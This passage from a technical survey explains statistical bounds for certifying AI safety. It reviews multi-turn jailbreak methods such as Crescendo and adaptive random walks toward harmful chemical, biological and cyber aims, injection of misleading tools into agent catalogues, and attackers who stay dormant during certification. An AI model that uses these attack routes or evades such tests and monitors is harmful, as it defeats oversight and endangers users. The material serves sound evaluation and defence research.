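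Liu and colleagues point out that measured safety was above the certified figure in every test. A correct bound requires this, but it is weak evidence that the bound is correct, because neither of their two attacks searched for the worst case. One made random edits of the kind they used to estimate the bound. The other imitated Crescendo, a published method that leads a model from harmless questions to harmful ones, but it used ten fixed scripts for each category of request, whereas the original adapts to the model's replies. By their own account, the original succeeds almost every time in fewer than ten turns, and another adaptive method, X-Teaming, succeeds 96% to 98% of the time. These adaptive attacks are outside the threat model, so they don't contradict the certificate, but they show that a certified safety of 0.55 against typing errors is almost no evidence of safety against an attacker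 who adapts over several turns.

### What training on single requests can promise

Developers often train a model to refuse single harmful requests and hope that it will also refuse them in long conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that success in such training does not guarantee this, because two models can have identical training scores on single requests while one is always safe in conversation and the other is unsafe on every turn. They also use the earlier arithmetic to put a lower bound on the risk. If an attack has at least a 5% chance of success on every turn, it has at least a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 turns.

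They then ask what extra assumptions would carry safety over from single requests to conversations. Let R be the expected number of unsafe turns. Their bound is

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L.

B is the risk the original model would have had at the same points in the same conversations. ρ is the share of that risk with a matching example in the training data, and training reduced the risk in those examples by a factor of at least e^Δ. The slack ε allows for differences between an example and the matching point in a conversation, and L is any risk that training added elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, R is at most 31% of B.

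This bound separates the ways in which training can fail to carry over, but it is not a certificate against all attackers. B adds up probabilities over every risky word position, so it can exceed the number of turns, and the bound may then be vacuous. All the quantities also depend on the conversations that one particular attack produces. A new attack can lead the model into situations with no matching example, which lowers ρ, or into situations where training made the model worse, which raises L.

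Li and colleagues report that the training method based on this analysis reduced the average attack success rate to 29.0% across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, compared with 52.8% for earlier methods.

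## Bounds estimated by sampling attacks

An attack success rate describes only the attacks that testers ran. If they draw those attacks at random from a declared distribution, they can use the number of successes to bound the failure rate over the whole distribution, with a stated confidence. Several papers call this bound a certificate, but it is weaker than a proof over a perturbation set because some attacks in the distribution may still succeed. If 1% of them do, for example, an attacker who finds those attacks can use them every time.

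### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws n attacks independently and the system withstands all of them. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0099, or about 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 trials with no failures, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

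Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method in 1934. If x of the n trials fail, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The same reasoning also gives a lower limit. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so the upper limit for 300 trials with no failures is 1.2%.

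The calculation assumes independent draws from one distribution and a judge who labels every outcome correctly. Conformal calibration, which sets a gate's threshold from labelled examples, needs a similar assumption about where new cases come from. For the bill-paying agent, 300 trials without a failure on bills from an attack generator would limit the failure rate on that generator's bills to 1%. The limit does not apply to a bill that a thief writes by hand, because that bill does not come from the generator.

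When testers sample attacks, no proof extends their results to the attacks they didn't sample. Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but a separate proof extends its result to every attack up to a certain size.

### Choosing tools from an open catalogue

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies the binomial bound to agents that choose tools from a catalogue where anyone can publish. A search program shortlists ten tools from about 300, and a language model picks one after reading their names and descriptions. In each round, a second language model adds five misleading tools to the catalogue. It then receives the agent's choice and writes five replacements for the next round. A run has ten rounds, and the agent passes only if it makes an acceptable choice in all ten.

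The table gives the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that passed, based on 1,000 runs per property with Llama-3.1 8B as the agent's model.

| What the agent has to do | Upper bound on runs passed |
|---|---|
| Choose a working tool over ones that look more authoritative | 0.20 |
| Find and choose a suitable tool among near-duplicates | 0.20 |
| Stay within the user's access rights | 0.65 |
| Choose a suitable tool instead of refusing | 0.73 |
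| Keep to the user's aim instead of a related one | 0.75 |

Without the added tools, the four models tested chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time, but all four had bounds of only about 0.20 on the two hardest properties.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes a single choice and the second describes ten correct choices in a row. The ten choices are clearly not independent. If they were, a model with 77% accuracy would get all ten right only 7% of the time, even with no attack, but Llama passed about 72% of the runs that tested whether it kept to the user's aim. So the need for ten correct choices can't explain most of the drop to 0.20. After a single round, which allows a fairer comparison, the bounds for the two hardest properties were already 0.50 and 0.55.

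An upper bound on an agent's success rate can prove that the agent is weak, but a safety claim needs a lower bound. An agent that failed every run would also satisfy an upper bound of 0.20. The worst attacker can do at least as much damage as the sampled attacks did, so an upper bound estimated from those attacks also holds against the worst attacker. A lower bound estimated from them might not, because the worst attacker could reduce the success rate below it.

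Yeon and colleagues also used the bounds to compare defences. When they guaranteed that a suitable tool was always on the shortlist, the bound for authoritative-looking tools rose from 0.20 to 0.43, so the model often chose badly even when it had a good option. The best of five existing defences raised the same bound from 0.20 to 0.30, and the best one against near-duplicates raised the bound for that attack to 0.45. With 1,000 runs, the bound is only about two percentage points above the observed share, so these improvements are probably real for the attacks sampled. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and another model judged their choices. It agreed with human judges on 93% of 200 checked outcomes, and correcting its false passes lowered the two main bounds by at most 0.05.

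### Conversations as random walks

For conversations, the tester must decide how to generate a realistic series of messages. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) start with 68 harmful aims, 40 concerning cybercrime and 28 concerning chemical or biological harm. For each aim, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions written by a model. A program links two questions if their embeddings are similar but not nearly identical. A conversation is a random walk of five questions along these links, with no question repeated.

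In one version, the walk must end at a question close to the harmful aim. In an adaptive version, the walk tends to move towards the aim when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. Another version ignores the links, picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak text. GPT-4o judges whether any of the five answers reveals the harmful information.

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each aim and version and calculated two-sided 95% intervals for the chance of a harmful answer. The table shows the median lower and upper limits across aims.

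| Model | Chemical and biological, adaptive walk | Cybercrime, adaptive walk | Cybercrime, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 2.8–20.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% | 8.6–31.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.6–40.3% | 39.3–68.2% | 37.4–66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 54.3–81.3% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2–73.5% | 56.5–83.0% | 65.2–89.2% |

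The two cybercrime columns use the same questions and models, but the results differ with the distribution. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4 is 3% to 21% with random questions and 20% to 47% with the adaptive walk, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the random questions. The adaptive walk follows one fixed rule, so its interval doesn't cover attackers who adapt in other ways or ask questions outside the list of 100.

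The width of the interval depends on how many conversations the testers sample (here 50), not on how many are possible (about nine billion sequences of five questions from a list of 100). But with a sample this small, even a test with no failures leaves an upper limit of 7.1%, the best result in the table. A company with a million such conversations a day could not accept that as evidence of safety. The figures are also medians, so they do not bound the risk for any particular aim.

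The lower limits are more informative. A lower limit of 72% for DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence that ordinary-looking questions could get harmful answers from it, assuming GPT-4o judged the answers correctly. All six models were out of date by late 2026, so the figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for assessing current products.

### Harm too rare to appear in a sample

When no failure appears in the sample, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer is zero, even if the model sometimes produces one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) get a better lower bound for a single fixed prompt by searching for harmful answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their program steers the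 search towards answers likely to be harmful, then adds up the original model's probabilities for the harmful ones it finds.

Suppose the search finds three different harmful answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million. The model's chance of giving a harmful answer to that prompt is at least 3.5 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 290,000 answers on average to produce one of the three. The bound has no confidence level, because any harmful answers the search missed can only raise the total. However, it depends on the judge, and it can't show that a prompt is safe.

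*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach, drawing answers from a different distribution and weighting each one by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. This estimates the risk but doesn't give a guaranteed lower bound. The experiments cover single requests to models that don't reason step by step before answering, and extending the method to conversations would require a model of how users reply.

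### When a failure takes several steps

Some harms require an agent to complete a series of steps, and full successes may be too rare to observe. Testers can instead divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and check whether it reaches it. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what testers can prove about an agent that makes many attempts if they observe no successes at any milestone.

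Their example uses a published test of two early Gemini models by Phuong and colleagues. The task had four milestones, and each model failed all ten unaided trials at every one. The most dangerous success probability that would still produce 40 failures at least 2.5% of the time is the same at each milestone:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088.

What this implies for a long series of attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row. A series of B attempts, each at one milestone, has B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most

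(B − 3) × p⁴.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent instead keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes anywhere in the series. The chance of that exceeds 1% at 11 attempts, so the same test record certifies only ten.

The main result gives the smallest number of clean trials that could certify a given limit. Let k be the number of milestones, ε the acceptable chance of completing the task, and 1 − α the confidence level. When many attempts are allowed and success remains rare, the number is approximately

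- ln(1/α) × (B / ε)^(1/k) if every failure erases all progress;
- ln(1/α) × B / (k! × ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean trials in the first case and 16 million in the second to certify, with four milestones and 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts. If the agent can save its progress at some milestones but not others, testers should concentrate on the long stretches between saves. Clean trials on the short stretches add little, because the agent will almost certainly get through those within the allowed attempts.

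These bounds assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. This is a strong assumption, and the test does not check it. Suppose some hidden condition makes every attempt succeed in 5% of deployments and fail in the rest. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 5% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%. An average success rate is therefore not enough to support the bound, as with per-step guarantees over a long run. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its failures or finds a route around a milestone.

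### Attackers who keep access after the test

Running more trials can't help if an attacker's behaviour changes after the test. Singh (2026) proves this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* for any test that ends with a permanent certificate and no further checks. If an attacker has no visible effect during the test but keeps access to the system afterwards, the possible test results have the same probabilities as they would for a system that nobody is attacking, so the two systems are equally likely to pass.

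Let 1 − γ be the lowest acceptable chance that an unattacked system passes. Let p be its normal rate of harmful events per task, v the rate when the attacker is active, and H the number of tasks after certification. The expected number of extra harmful events can then be at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

If an unattacked system passes the test 95% of the time and causes no harm, and an active attacker causes harm in half of all tasks, the expected harm over 100 later tasks is 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5 events. The formula doesn't include the number of trials in the test. A longer or stricter test lowers the expected harm only if it rejects more unattacked systems.

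The certificate remains statistically correct for the test period, but it does not cover later operation, when the attacker may act differently. The theorem covers only attackers who can keep their access and stay unnoticed during the test, so it does not apply if an operator can rule out such access. But an agent that reads web pages and emails from strangers is exposed every day to attackers who had no part in the test.

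Continued monitoring can limit harm if someone can stop the system. Singh describes a monitor that tracks harmful events and permanently shuts the system down when there are too many. Whatever the attacker does, the number of harmful events above a chosen reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, instead of in proportion to it. In tests with up to 24 tasks per run, monitoring reduced harmful events from 12.0 to 3.8 per run, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current reading. Much of the reduction came from stopping early, since the system carried out only about 12 tasks per run.

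The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack, which by the binomial bound puts the false-alarm rate below about 6%. The monitor needs a reliable record of which events were harmful, and it acts only after some harm has occurred. That delay may be acceptable for small payments that a bank can reverse, but not for a single transfer that empties an account.

### A failure rate set by a regulator

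Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making statistical bounds part of AI regulation. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but gives no acceptable failure rate, and that the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST doesn't give one either. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and define the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then test a random sample of those inputs and show that the upper bound on the system's failure probability is below that limit.

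This approach separates a political decision about acceptable risk from the technical work of measuring it, and an outside body could repeat the test without seeing inside the model. It would also improve on fixed benchmarks. Levy and Perl cite a study in which changes of format that kept the meaning made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A random sample over many formats would measure this variation, which a benchmark with one version of each request could miss.

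The proposal does not cover attackers, however. Its statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, measure failures under random changes, and Levy and Perl state that these tools exclude malicious attacks. A certificate for how an agent reacts to random typing errors would therefore be no evidence about prompt injection, although a buyer could easily read "certified" as covering both.

Their target is also far beyond what sampling can establish. They take the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours and apply it to an automatic braking system. Even with no failures, the binomial bound needs about 4.6 billion trials to limit the failure rate to one in a billion with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to combine results from different images, would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ images.

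RoMA needs fewer trials for each image because it fits a normal curve to the model's confidence in its best wrong answer and uses it to estimate how often that confidence would become dangerously high. This requires the curve to be accurate for events much rarer than any in the sample. For language models with random typing errors, the confidence values often fail a test for normality, which voids the formal guarantee. In one such case the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than the aviation limit. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow group of inputs on which the system fails badly, which is what an attacker would look for.

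Regulators would also have to control repeated testing. Levy and Perl expect developers to retrain and retest a system that fails. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 14 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Regulators would need to count every attempt, require stronger evidence after each failure, and keep the test samples secret so that developers could not train on them.

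With these controls, a sampled bound could reasonably set a minimum standard for ordinary reliability, at limits like one in 1,000, but it can't justify ending checks. Levy and Perl want a new test after any material change and a monitor that detects inputs outside the certified range. Singh notes that the AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and that NIST's framework calls for similar monitoring. For systems exposed to attackers, those duties seem more important than the initial certificate.

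### Where sampling is the best evidence

Sampling often gives the best evidence available when nobody is trying to make the system fail. The bill-paying agent may misread honest bills because of poor scans or unusual layouts. No formula describes all such bills, so a proof over a perturbation set can't cover them. But the operator can draw 3,000 past bills at random and compare the agent's readings with the correct payments. If the agent made no errors, its error rate on bills of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The operator would need a new sample after changing the model or taking on many new suppliers.

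Sampling is also useful for properties that depend on meaning, such as whether a summary leaves out an important complaint. No program can check this property for every possible document, but human judges can assess a few hundred summaries.

When a system faces attackers, sampling is most useful for deciding whether to reject it. If an agent makes an unauthorised payment in 30 of 100 sampled attacks, the true success rate for that kind of attack is at least 22% with 95% confidence, and a determined attacker could do at least as well. This gives the operator good reason not to deploy the agent. If all 100 attacks fail, the operator knows only that the success rate for that kind of attack is probably below 3%, and would still need a limit on payments that doesn't depend on the model.
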